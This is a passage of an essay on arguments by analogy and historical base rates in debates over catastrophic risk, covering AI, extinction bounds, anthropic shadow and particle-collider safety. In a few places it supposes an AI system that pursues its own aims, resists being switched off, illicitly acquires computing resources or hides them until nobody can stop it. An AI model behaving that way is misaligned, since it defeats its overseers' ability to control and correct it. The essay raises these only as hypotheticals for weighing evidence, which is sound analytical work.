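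Rothman and Greenland (2005) object in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that inventive scientists "can find analogies everywhere", so an analogy can at best suggest a more elaborate hypothesis to test. They add that a lack of analogies shows only a lack of imagination or experience. They therefore agree with Aronson that a missing precedent proves nothing, but they think a known precedent provides hardly any evidence, whereas Aronson considers it strong evidence. If they are right, the asymmetry thesis fails because alarming analogies are as weak as reassuring ones.

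Their objection is a version of the problem that an advocate would have found some analogy anyway, and it is stronger against some comparisons than others. Nobody had to search for thalidomide and rubella, because every doctor in 1965 knew about them before anyone suspected the next drug. The comparison is also narrow, since it concerns the same kind of exposure, stage of life and injury. A comparison between a future technology and the conquest of Mexico has neither advantage, so the objection is stronger there.

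Rothman and Greenland also give an example that should worry people who dismiss warnings with a clever comparison. In 1861, a writer named Cheever illustrated ridiculous inference with a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed the vermin on the bodies of the sick, but body lice do transmit typhus.

### Claims of equal strength

People who say that danger is easier to support often compare a modest claim about danger with a very strong claim about safety. It helps to set out both kinds for both sides:

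| | Danger | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Modest claim | It might do serious harm | It might be safe |
| Strong claim | It will probably do serious harm | It is safe |

The argument about routes does separate "it might do serious harm" from "it is safe", because one open route is enough to support the first claim, while the second requires every route to be closed. If "might" means that the risk is too large to ignore and "safe" means that the risk is small enough to ignore, the two claims are opposites, so whatever supports one counts against the other.

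The argument applies equally to both modest claims. The muskrats that overran Europe and the hundreds of failed attempts to introduce birds are both evidence of what might happen with the next introduced species. Anyone who accepts the muskrats as support for "it might do serious harm" has no logical reason to reject the birds as support for "it might be safe".

An alarming analogy also has trouble supporting the claim that something will probably do serious harm. Identifying one way harm could happen shows only that it is possible. To show that harm is probable, we also need a rate or a mechanism, and the same is true of the claim that something will probably be safe.

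Even the bottom row of the table compares claims of unequal strength. Suppose "it is safe" means that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000. An equally strong claim of danger would be that the chance is above 999 in 1,000, and no analogy could support that either. Very confident claims of either safety or danger are hard to support by analogy.

The strong form of the asymmetry thesis is therefore wrong, but it seems right because of how many disputes are set up. The people who warn need only show that something might happen, while everyone expects the people who reassure to show that it won't. This real disadvantage for the reassuring side comes from what each side has agreed to prove. It shrinks when the people who warn want an expensive remedy, since a mere possibility seldom justifies one. It also shrinks when the reassuring side claims only that the risk is too small to justify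 the cost.

### How to act and what to believe

The argument from the consequences of error has a different weakness. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because their job is to assign probabilities to them. Isaac Levi objected that deciding how to act differs from deciding what to believe, and that only the first requires a judgement about what matters.

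Rudner had already answered the objection about probabilities. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 5% has to accept another hypothesis, that 5% is the right figure, and the same question arises about that. Douglas defends this reply and adds a practical problem. Epidemiologists, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong about rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the final result.

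In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen thinks that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey and Levi. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments.

The asymmetry thesis does not depend on whether Rudner is right. Even if he is, how serious a mistake would be determines how much evidence to demand, but it cannot change how much evidence an analogy supplies. Douglas insists that evidence and values are different things, however closely they mix in practice. Hill also separated them, saying that on scientific grounds evidence should be judged independently of what depends on the judgement, before he turned to what to do.

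Hill's advice does not always favour caution. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. He would accept fair evidence for replacing a workplace oil that probably caused cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. All of these actions rest on claims of danger, and Hill wanted stronger evidence when acting would burden people more.

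A simple rule expresses the same idea. If a precaution would cost C and prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when:

probability of the harm > C / L

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, so prevention is worthwhile if the catastrophe's probability is above 1%. An alarming analogy with a likelihood ratio of 3 could raise the probability from 0.5% to about 1.5% and justify the precaution. A reassuring analogy of equal strength, with a ratio of one third, could lower it from 1.5% to about 0.5% and justify dropping the precaution.

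The low threshold may explain why reassuring analogies seem worthless. If the probability starts at 10%, the same reassuring analogy lowers it to about 3.6%, which cuts the estimated risk by nearly two thirds. But the precaution is still clearly worth taking, so an official could easily conclude that the analogy made no difference. A second, equally strong and independent analogy would bring the probability close to the threshold.

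### The consistency objection

People who warn of a new catastrophe often reject reassuring precedents because they think this time is different. When someone points out that the public feared many earlier technologies that did little harm, those who warn about AI reply that none of those technologies could outthink its makers. Critics answer that if AI is too different for us to learn about it from the history of technology, then the alarming precedents from conquest and evolution must be rejected for the same reason.

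AI companies have an obvious interest in this debate, and one of them, Mechanize, has complained about how much the warnings rely on comparisons. Its *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies to critics who said that the company's work would destroy the world. Mechanize objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with long parables and analogies instead of evidence.

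The objection is sound as far as general novelty is concerned. Suppose a relevant alarming precedent would turn up with a probability of 0.30 if the threat is real and 0.10 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. An irrelevant one would turn up with a probability of 0.20 either way. If the new case is so strange that any precedent has only a 10% chance of being relevant, the ratio becomes:

(0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.21 / 0.19 ≈ 1.1

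For a reassuring precedent of the same quality, the ratio moves from one third to 0.19/0.21, or about 0.9. Doubt about relevance moves both ratios towards 1, where they have no effect.

Some people who take these dangers seriously do discount alarming comparisons. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* treats both biology and AI as major sources of catastrophic risk, but compares them point by point and finds the differences much more compelling than the similarities.

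The best reply to the consistency objection is that a new case is never different in general. It differs in particular ways, and a given difference can be critical for one comparison and harmless to another. Take two comparisons with a future AI system. The reassuring one is with earlier machines, which mostly did little harm, and the alarming one is with the conquest of Mexico:

| What may be true of the AI | Compared with earlier machines | Compared with Cortés |
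|---|---|---|
| It pursues aims of its own | Critical difference | Likeness |
| It is more capable than the people around it | Critical difference | Likeness, in weapons and experience of conquest |
| People can test it before they rely on it | Likeness | Critical difference if the tests work |
| People can withdraw a faulty version | Likeness | Critical difference if they act in time |

Earlier machines did little harm partly because they had no aims and their owners could switch them off. If a future AI has aims and resists being switched off, the reassuring comparison with those machines fails. The same difference does not weaken the alarming comparison with the conquest of Mexico, because the conquerors had aims too. Someone who warns of danger can therefore reject the first precedent and keep the second without being inconsistent.

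This reply works only if the speaker goes through the whole table. The last two rows weaken the alarming comparison but not the reassuring one, so a speaker who mentions only the first two is doing what the critics complain about. It also helps to name the differences that matter before looking at any precedents. Otherwise a speaker can always find a new way in which AI differs from the latest reassuring example, and no reassuring example could ever count.

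Discarding the precedents on both sides would not show that the new thing is safe. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that because nobody can predict what AI will do, we should go ahead with it. Alexander thinks this argument is bad even though he expects things to turn out well, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%. If the precedents are uninformative, we keep the probability we had before we looked at them, which could be high or low.

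Cowen argued that predictions of destruction are easier to argue for than predictions of safety, because it is hard to describe how everything in a changed world will hold together. He is probably right, since one route to disaster is enough. But a story that is so easy to construct is weak evidence, like an analogy that an advocate would have found whether or not the claim was true.

### Asking for a working demonstration

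People in computer security have thought hard about this imbalance. Herley (2016) begins *Unfalsifiability of security claims* by observing that we can find out that a system is insecure, by seeing someone break into it, but can never find out that it is secure. A system with no known flaw may still have one that nobody has found. So far, this resembles the asymmetry thesis.

Herley, however, treats the imbalance as a problem for the people who warn, because nobody can refute a claim that a system is insecure if its security can never be observed. As he says in IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." Even years without an attack don't refute the claim, because an attack may still come, and the same is true of any warning of a catastrophe that sets no date.

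As a result, precautions accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify dropping one. Experts have told people to use a different strong password for every account, which for 100 accounts means remembering about as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley found no evidence that the standard advice on passwords improves results. He mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, though he does not claim that this shows the password was secure.

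Herley also criticises inferring "will" from "can". He quotes a textbook's claim that attackers "can (and will)" use any means available, although most things that can happen never do. An alarming analogy encourages the same error, because a vivid example of what can happen is easy to mistake for a prediction.

Many security researchers guard against this by asking for a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of an attack. They may dismiss a report of a flaw that comes without one. In 2018, the researchers who revealed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel's processors, demonstrated it by reading passwords from another program's memory. After that, it was hard to call the danger theoretical. By this standard, an analogy with an earlier attack is not enough reason to believe in a new danger.

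Security specialists make exceptions to the rule. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, regularly fixes crashes that show signs of corrupted memory because it presumes that, with enough effort, somebody could turn some of them into attacks. It has no demonstration of such an attack, but a great many past attacks began with crashes of that kind. This is a good argument by analogy because the mechanism is the same and the record is huge. Cryptographers also held a conference in 2006 on replacing codes that a quantum computer could break, when such machines had only factored 15 into 3 and 5. They had a mathematical proof that a large enough machine would succeed, and they knew that replacing the codes would take many years.

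The rule also suits some claims better than others. If someone says a program has a particular flaw, it is fair to ask them to show it. But if a company says its program has no serious flaws, a critic can doubt this without finding one, because so many companies have made that claim and been wrong.

A full demonstration of an unprecedented catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. A security researcher can test an attack on a copy of a program, but there is no copy of the biosphere in which to test the release of a mirror bacterium. Anyone who refuses to believe such a warning until it comes true will believe it too late to prevent the catastrophe.

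But parts of a catastrophe can often be demonstrated, and it is reasonable to demand those demonstrations. Chemists have tested mirror proteins without making anything alive, and AI researchers have studied unintended behaviour in systems too weak to do much damage. When a step can be tested safely and the people who warn of it have not tried, an audience has good reason to ask why. Herley similarly asks security experts to say under what conditions a precaution should make a visible difference. Lifeboats, for example, make a visible difference to passengers only if the ship sinks.

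## What past survival and past rates can show

Nobody can safely demonstrate a whole catastrophe, so both sides also appeal to long historical records. People who doubt a new warning point out that the disasters predicted in earlier warnings did not happen, or that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. People who take it seriously point to how often large disasters have happened. These are still arguments by analogy, but they use many source cases instead of one.

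### Earlier predictions that failed

In an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an argument that often comes up in debates about AI, that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander looks for a better version of the argument, partly because a similar one from the other side had once appealed to him. In that argument, the AI researcher Stuart Russell pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The two stories are of very little use as existence proofs, because few people are absolutely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible or that AI will be a disaster.

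The coffee story might also remind people of other false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, but they can just as easily think of tobacco and leaded petrol, which did great harm before the public worried enough about them. Alexander concludes that anyone who uses false alarms as a rule of thumb must first show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has.

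Someone who has just heard a warning needs to know how often warnings come true, and dangers that nobody warned about don't affect that rate. Suppose a historian collected every serious warning of mass death from the past century and found that 10% had come true. If we knew nothing else about a new warning, we should give it a 10% chance of coming true. Most such warnings would then be false, but governments should still investigate new ones, because 10% is a very high probability for a disaster of that size.

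Nobody has made such a collection, and a single case an advocate picked is almost worthless as a sample. Even the coffee case is hard to score. According to Alexander, rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to Ryan Briggs, who observed that many people have predicted the end of the world at the hands of superhuman beings and that, as far as we know, all of them were wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust new predictions made in the same way. But if the earlier predictions relied on scripture and a new one relies on laboratory experiments, the earlier failures give us little information about the experiments.

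Briggs replied that warnings about AI match messianic prophecies too closely for coincidence. One reader suggested another explanation, that the risk is real but people describe it with stories they already know because it is strange. The resemblance alone can't show which explanation is right. That depends on people's reasons for believing the warning, which may have little to do with how they tell it.

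### Choosing a reference class

To calculate a rate, a forecaster needs a set of past cases, called a reference class. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compiled one for large disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% occurred at about 0.2% a year, which implies a 5% chance of another in the next 25 years. All of these events were wars, famines or epidemics.

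Starting the reference class in about 1960 would give a much lower rate than starting it earlier, because the world has been unusually calm since then. Neither starting date is obviously right, since better farming may have made famines permanently rarer, but Steinhardt suspects that the decline in major wars may be ending.

How we describe the new case matters even more. No technology has by itself caused a disaster of this size, so if AI is just another technology, the record is reassuring. Steinhardt instead looks at what drove past disasters and extinctions, and finds mainly huge natural events, organisms that copy themselves, and organised groups of people seeking land or power. An AI system that could copy itself and coordinate with others would resemble the last two. Steinhardt's approach is better than classifying AI by its label because, like the four-step check, it is based on how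 the harm came about.

In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared six reference classes for the effects of AI more capable than people over fifty years:

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species they drove extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
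| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7% | 50% | 20% |

By combining the classes in different ways, Freitas-Groff got probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff presents these figures as a starting point and expects people to adjust them in light of other arguments.

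The figures for earlier inventions show how much depends on choices that have nothing to do with history. None of those inventions caused human extinction, so the plain frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff used a prior that works as if half an extinction had already happened in one trial. After n harmless inventions, the estimate is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

This gives about 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for eighty-one, roughly the range in the table. Grouping inventions into a few broad categories therefore gives a risk about ten times as high as counting them separately, even though the past record is the same. That record rules out very little, because if each of seven inventions had a 48% chance of ending humanity, there would still be about a 1% chance of surviving them all.

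The average for newly capable species also depends on how it is calculated. The usual weighted mean gives 6.7%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, gives 0.5%.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with the class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to get a high or low answer. The second point is more useful. In the table, the highest average chance of extinction comes from the effect of new species on old ones, so two people who disagree about the risk can discuss whether an AI would compete with humanity as a new species competes with old ones, instead of exchanging numbers.

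### Is any reference class suitable for AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that having a reference class is a matter of degree. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from similar drivers, though a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to forecast. Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015 had no exact precedent, but forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. They think AI is much further from any precedent. Past extinctions of animals, for example, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

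They contrast this with asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur and how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38%. Those records can't show which estimate is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives an event a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling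 them apart with a standard scoring rule.

Freitas-Groff's highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about precise figures. But a missing reference class does not make every number equally reasonable. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody would take seriously a forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years if it came without evidence. Readers who reject that forecast are judging 80% far too high, even though they have no reference class for alien landings either.

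Narayanan and Kapoor's objection counts equally against reassuring figures, such as one in a million. A government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and its decision will imply a rough view of the risk even if no official writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an official who wants to impose costly rules needs a better justification than a forecaster's guess.

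### Do uneventful years count as evidence?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that more years without a catastrophe won't settle whether a warning of one is credible. The essay calls a probability canonical if the available evidence leads every reasonable scientific approach to about the same figure. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep collecting relevant data, even though no such impact has occurred in human history. The essay argues that the chance of doom from AI is not canonical, because another year without disaster fits both a model in which AI is safe and one in which it eventually kills everyone. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and people's prior probabilities hardly change.

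The essay traces those priors partly to analogies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they think it will make them immortal. Someone thinking of surgery will find recovery simpler to imagine, while someone thinking of an asteroid will find destruction simpler. If simpler stories get higher priors and no evidence corrects them, the choice of analogy may determine the final probability.

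Whether uneventful years count as evidence depends on what the fatal model predicts. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, while the safe model gives 0.1%. After one uneventful year, the likelihood ratio for the fatal model is:

0.90 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90

The ratio for a single year is close to 1, as the essay says, but the ratios multiply over successive years. The result is 0.35 after ten such years and 0.04 after thirty, and thirty years would lower the probability of the fatal model from 50% to about 4%. Under any model with a steady yearly risk of 1%, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000, so the essay would be wrong about such a model when it says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged.

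The argument is much stronger against a model in which danger begins only when AI passes some level of ability, as many warnings about AI assume. Both this model and the safe model predict quiet years until then, so the ratio really is 1. But people who hold such a model usually have some idea of when AI will reach the dangerous level, and if AI passes that level without a disaster, their model loses support. The problem is therefore worst for a warning that gives neither a date nor a level.

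Models may also predict different warning signs. One of the essay's examples is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million worth of computing resources without human direction. Suppose the fatal model gives this a 30% chance each year before the catastrophe, and the safe model gives it 5%. These invented figures would have the following effects on someone who began at 50%:

| What people observe | Likelihood ratio for the fatal model | New probability |
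|---|---|---|
| The sign appears in the first year | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 | 86% |
| The sign does not appear for one year | 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74 | 42% |
| The sign does not appear for five years | 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22 | 18% |

If a model predicts a warning sign before a catastrophe, years without a catastrophe are informative when they are also years without the sign. The essay accepts this and recommends that people with rival views agree beforehand on which signs would precede a catastrophe and what each would mean. Its main claim is therefore about models that make the same predictions until disaster strikes, but many models of unprecedented catastrophes make different predictions before then.

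According to the essay, agreement will probably be difficult because rivals may read the same event in opposite ways. If an AI finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, while another may see a warning that will prompt governments to act. The second reading includes a prediction, and it loses support if governments do nothing over the next few years. It therefore helps to write down what each reading implies before the event occurs.

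A fatal model is harder to test if it predicts that a dangerous AI would hide its resources until nobody could stop it. The absence of visible signs is then not evidence against the model. Investigators would need tests that could reveal a hidden system, and people who hold the model should be willing to name those tests.

The essay also criticises definitions such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Forecasters may therefore be estimating different events without realising it. This problem does not affect forecasts of human extinction, which is easier to define.

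### Surviving for 200,000 years

Time is much more informative when there has been a lot of it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving t years is:

(1 − μ)ᵗ

With t = 200,000, the results are:

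| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | less than one in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | about 79% |

A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. A risk of 1 in 87,000 is unlikely but possible, since about one in ten species facing it would last as long as ours has. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 gives the same one-in-ten chance of survival.

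The method is attractive because it needs no list of hazards. It covers asteroids, eruptions and diseases. It also covers natural hazards that nobody has identified, which usually weaken arguments for safety, because our ancestors were exposed to those hazards too and survived. The method is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the asymmetry thesis, because it uses a past record to support the claim that the risk from a whole class of hazards is small.

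Other records are consistent with the bound. Fossil estimates suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly chance of extinction of at most about 1.8 in a million. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. One recent estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, almost as often as the bound would allow for extinction, but most of these eruptions evidently did not come close to killing everyone.

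The bound is also a useful check on Steinhardt's figures, in which disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If that pattern continued all the way to extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years would be far below one in a million billion. So either the pattern stops holding before extinction, or the risk was much lower for most of our past. The first is plausible because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction.

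### Why survival does not clear new hazards

The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Our ancestors did not live with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from either. By the same standard that puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 per year, surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons, since 1945, rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%.

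Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate how high the newer risks may be. During the crisis, President Kennedy thought the chance of a nuclear war was between a third and a half. If the chance was one in three and only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with the record. Both numbers are guesses, but the example shows that the risk from a hazard with a short history can easily exceed that bound.

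Some hazards are partly natural. A new disease, for example, may come from an animal, as in the past, but spread by air travel. The bound still helps a little in these cases. Anyone who says that such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times worse, and probably much more. A reader can then fairly ask which conditions did this.

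People sometimes apply a formula of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to short records. If an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next trial as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten uneventful years with a new technology, the rule gives a chance of disaster in the eleventh year of 1/12, or about 8%. But the rule begins by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of disaster in the very first year. Ten quiet years have brought that down, but most of what remains comes from the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff's prior also begins at 50% but puts more weight on extreme values, and someone else might begin at one in a million and hold that view as firmly as if it rested on a million years of records:

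| Starting assumption | Yearly risk after 10 uneventful years | After 200,000 uneventful years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 12 | 1 in 200,002 |
| Freitas-Groff's prior | 1 in 22 | 1 in 400,002 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000,010 | 1 in 1,200,000 |

After ten years, the highest estimate is more than 80,000 times the lowest, but after 200,000 years it is only about six times as high. A long record brings even very different initial estimates fairly close together, while a short one barely changes them. So 8% is a poor estimate of the danger from a ten-year-old technology, and ten years without disaster are poor evidence that it is safe.

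### Would survivors see anything else?

All arguments from survival face a well-known objection. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have killed their ancestors.

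Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose one has a 50% chance of occurring in some long period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds like ours, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive in five of them. Only five of the 55 worlds that still have people in them have an eruption in their past:

5 / 55 ≈ 9%

The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the eruption becomes deadlier, and if nobody could survive one, no survivor would find one in the past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for such events. They think the problem affects natural hazards such as asteroids, eruptions and solar flares, to the extent that scientists rely on records from the Earth. Observations of distant galaxies are less affected, because they would show exploding stars whether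 or not one had sterilised the Earth.

*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to people who predict the end of the world, and suggests that for all we know they "may be great at their job". We only hear about their failures because a success would have left no one to report it. This argument applies at most to predictions that everyone will die. It can't excuse failed predictions about coffee or overpopulation, since many people would have survived to confirm them if they had come true.

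The arithmetic in the eruption example is correct, but critics reject the conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), by Toby Crisford, argues that the ordinary estimate from past frequency is probably fine. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, explains why. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because people are more likely to survive on a quiet planet, and the two effects cancel out.

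A larger example makes this easier to see. Imagine a million dangerous planets where the chance of an eruption is 1/2 in each period, and a million quieter ones where it is 1/11. On both kinds, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, some planets have had exactly one eruption and still have people on them:

| | Dangerous planets | Quieter planets |
|---|---|---|
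| Number at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Had exactly one eruption | about 5,400 | about 386,000 |
| Of those, still have people | about 540 | about 38,600 |

People who find one eruption in eleven periods should think it about 72 times more likely that they live on a quieter planet than on a dangerous one. The ratio would be the same if eruptions were harmless, because the 10% chance of survival lowers the probability of this record equally for both kinds of planet. The estimate from the observed frequency, 1/11, is therefore sound. It is far too low for dangerous planets, but hardly any of the survivors live on them.

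Supporters of the objection often compare the record with a fishing net. If the net has six-inch holes and catches only large fish, you can't infer how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is a sign that there are no small fish. Similarly, the existence of people to examine the record is a sign that the Earth has been fairly safe.

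Readers of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argued about whether estimating a risk from past outcomes is different when one of the outcomes is death. Crisford imagined flipping a biased coin many times and sometimes painting a blue tile red when the coin lands on heads. People whose tile is still blue will have seen too few heads on average, but they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. The essay's author replied that a person can see a red tile but cannot observe being dead. Thomas answers this kind of reply by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so there is no selection effect and the observed frequency is the right estimate. A person on Earth has the same facts about the Earth and should reach the same estimate.

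Not everyone will accept the comparison with the Martian. In a universe with enough planets, some people will look back on a long, lucky history even if nearly all planets are deadly. Survival therefore shows little if the evidence is only that some people exist somewhere, but a lot if the evidence is that the Earth survived. Thomas expects disagreement about how much a person should infer merely from existing, but argues that we can reason about chances in the ordinary way without resolving it. That seems right, because we know which planet we are studying and it would be strange to ignore that.

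The bound on natural extinction holds up fairly well even if the objection has some force. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested it by assuming that a species must pass a further step, such as inventing language or science, before it can examine its own past. If that step happens by chance, the strictest version of the bound rises by only about 20%. The rise is small because the few species that reached the step in time on a very dangerous planet would have done so unusually quickly, and so would look back on a short history. The bound fails only if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even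 in this extreme case.

*A Pin and a Balloon* extends the objection by suggesting that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, though it accepts that such catastrophes probably leave us millions of years. Like a pin bursting an over-inflated balloon, human activity such as warming the climate might then set off a disaster more easily than the record implies. This argument depends on the selection effect that Thomas rejects. It also requires a hazard that builds up over time, because an event with the same chance every year is never overdue.

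Evidence of near misses can help even if the philosophical dispute remains unsettled, because a disaster that almost killed everyone leaves survivors who can find its traces. If deadly eruptions had been common, we should expect signs of several narrow escapes. The best candidate is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which some researchers think reduced humanity to a small number of people. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. The apes are especially good evidence, since human scientists could have existed to study them whether or not ape populations had collapsed.

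## Analogies used to argue for safety: particle colliders and untested chemicals

Physicists have cited the survival of distant stars as evidence that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth, much as researchers into ancient eruptions cited the great apes. Their argument is the strongest counterexample to the asymmetry thesis, because they inferred that something new was safe largely from what had already happened in nature.

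A collider speeds up two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called one disaster scenario "not plausible", but safety questions spread through the media anyway. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues to review the possible disasters.

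*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers three dangers. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. They might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or they might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, which might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the planet.

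### What cosmic rays have already done

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei like those in RHIC. To compare their collisions with a collider's, physicists first had to decide what makes a collision dangerous. The energy has to be concentrated in a very small volume. Total energy is the wrong measure, because a bat hitting a fastball involves more of it than a collision between two particles in any collider.

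The danger to empty space is the simplest to assess. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, the total is about 10⁴⁷. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions set off a change, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most roughly:

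2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two gold nuclei are about 10¹⁰ times rarer, and the limit for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (The observation selection effect matters here, since nobody would have survived such a change to record it.)

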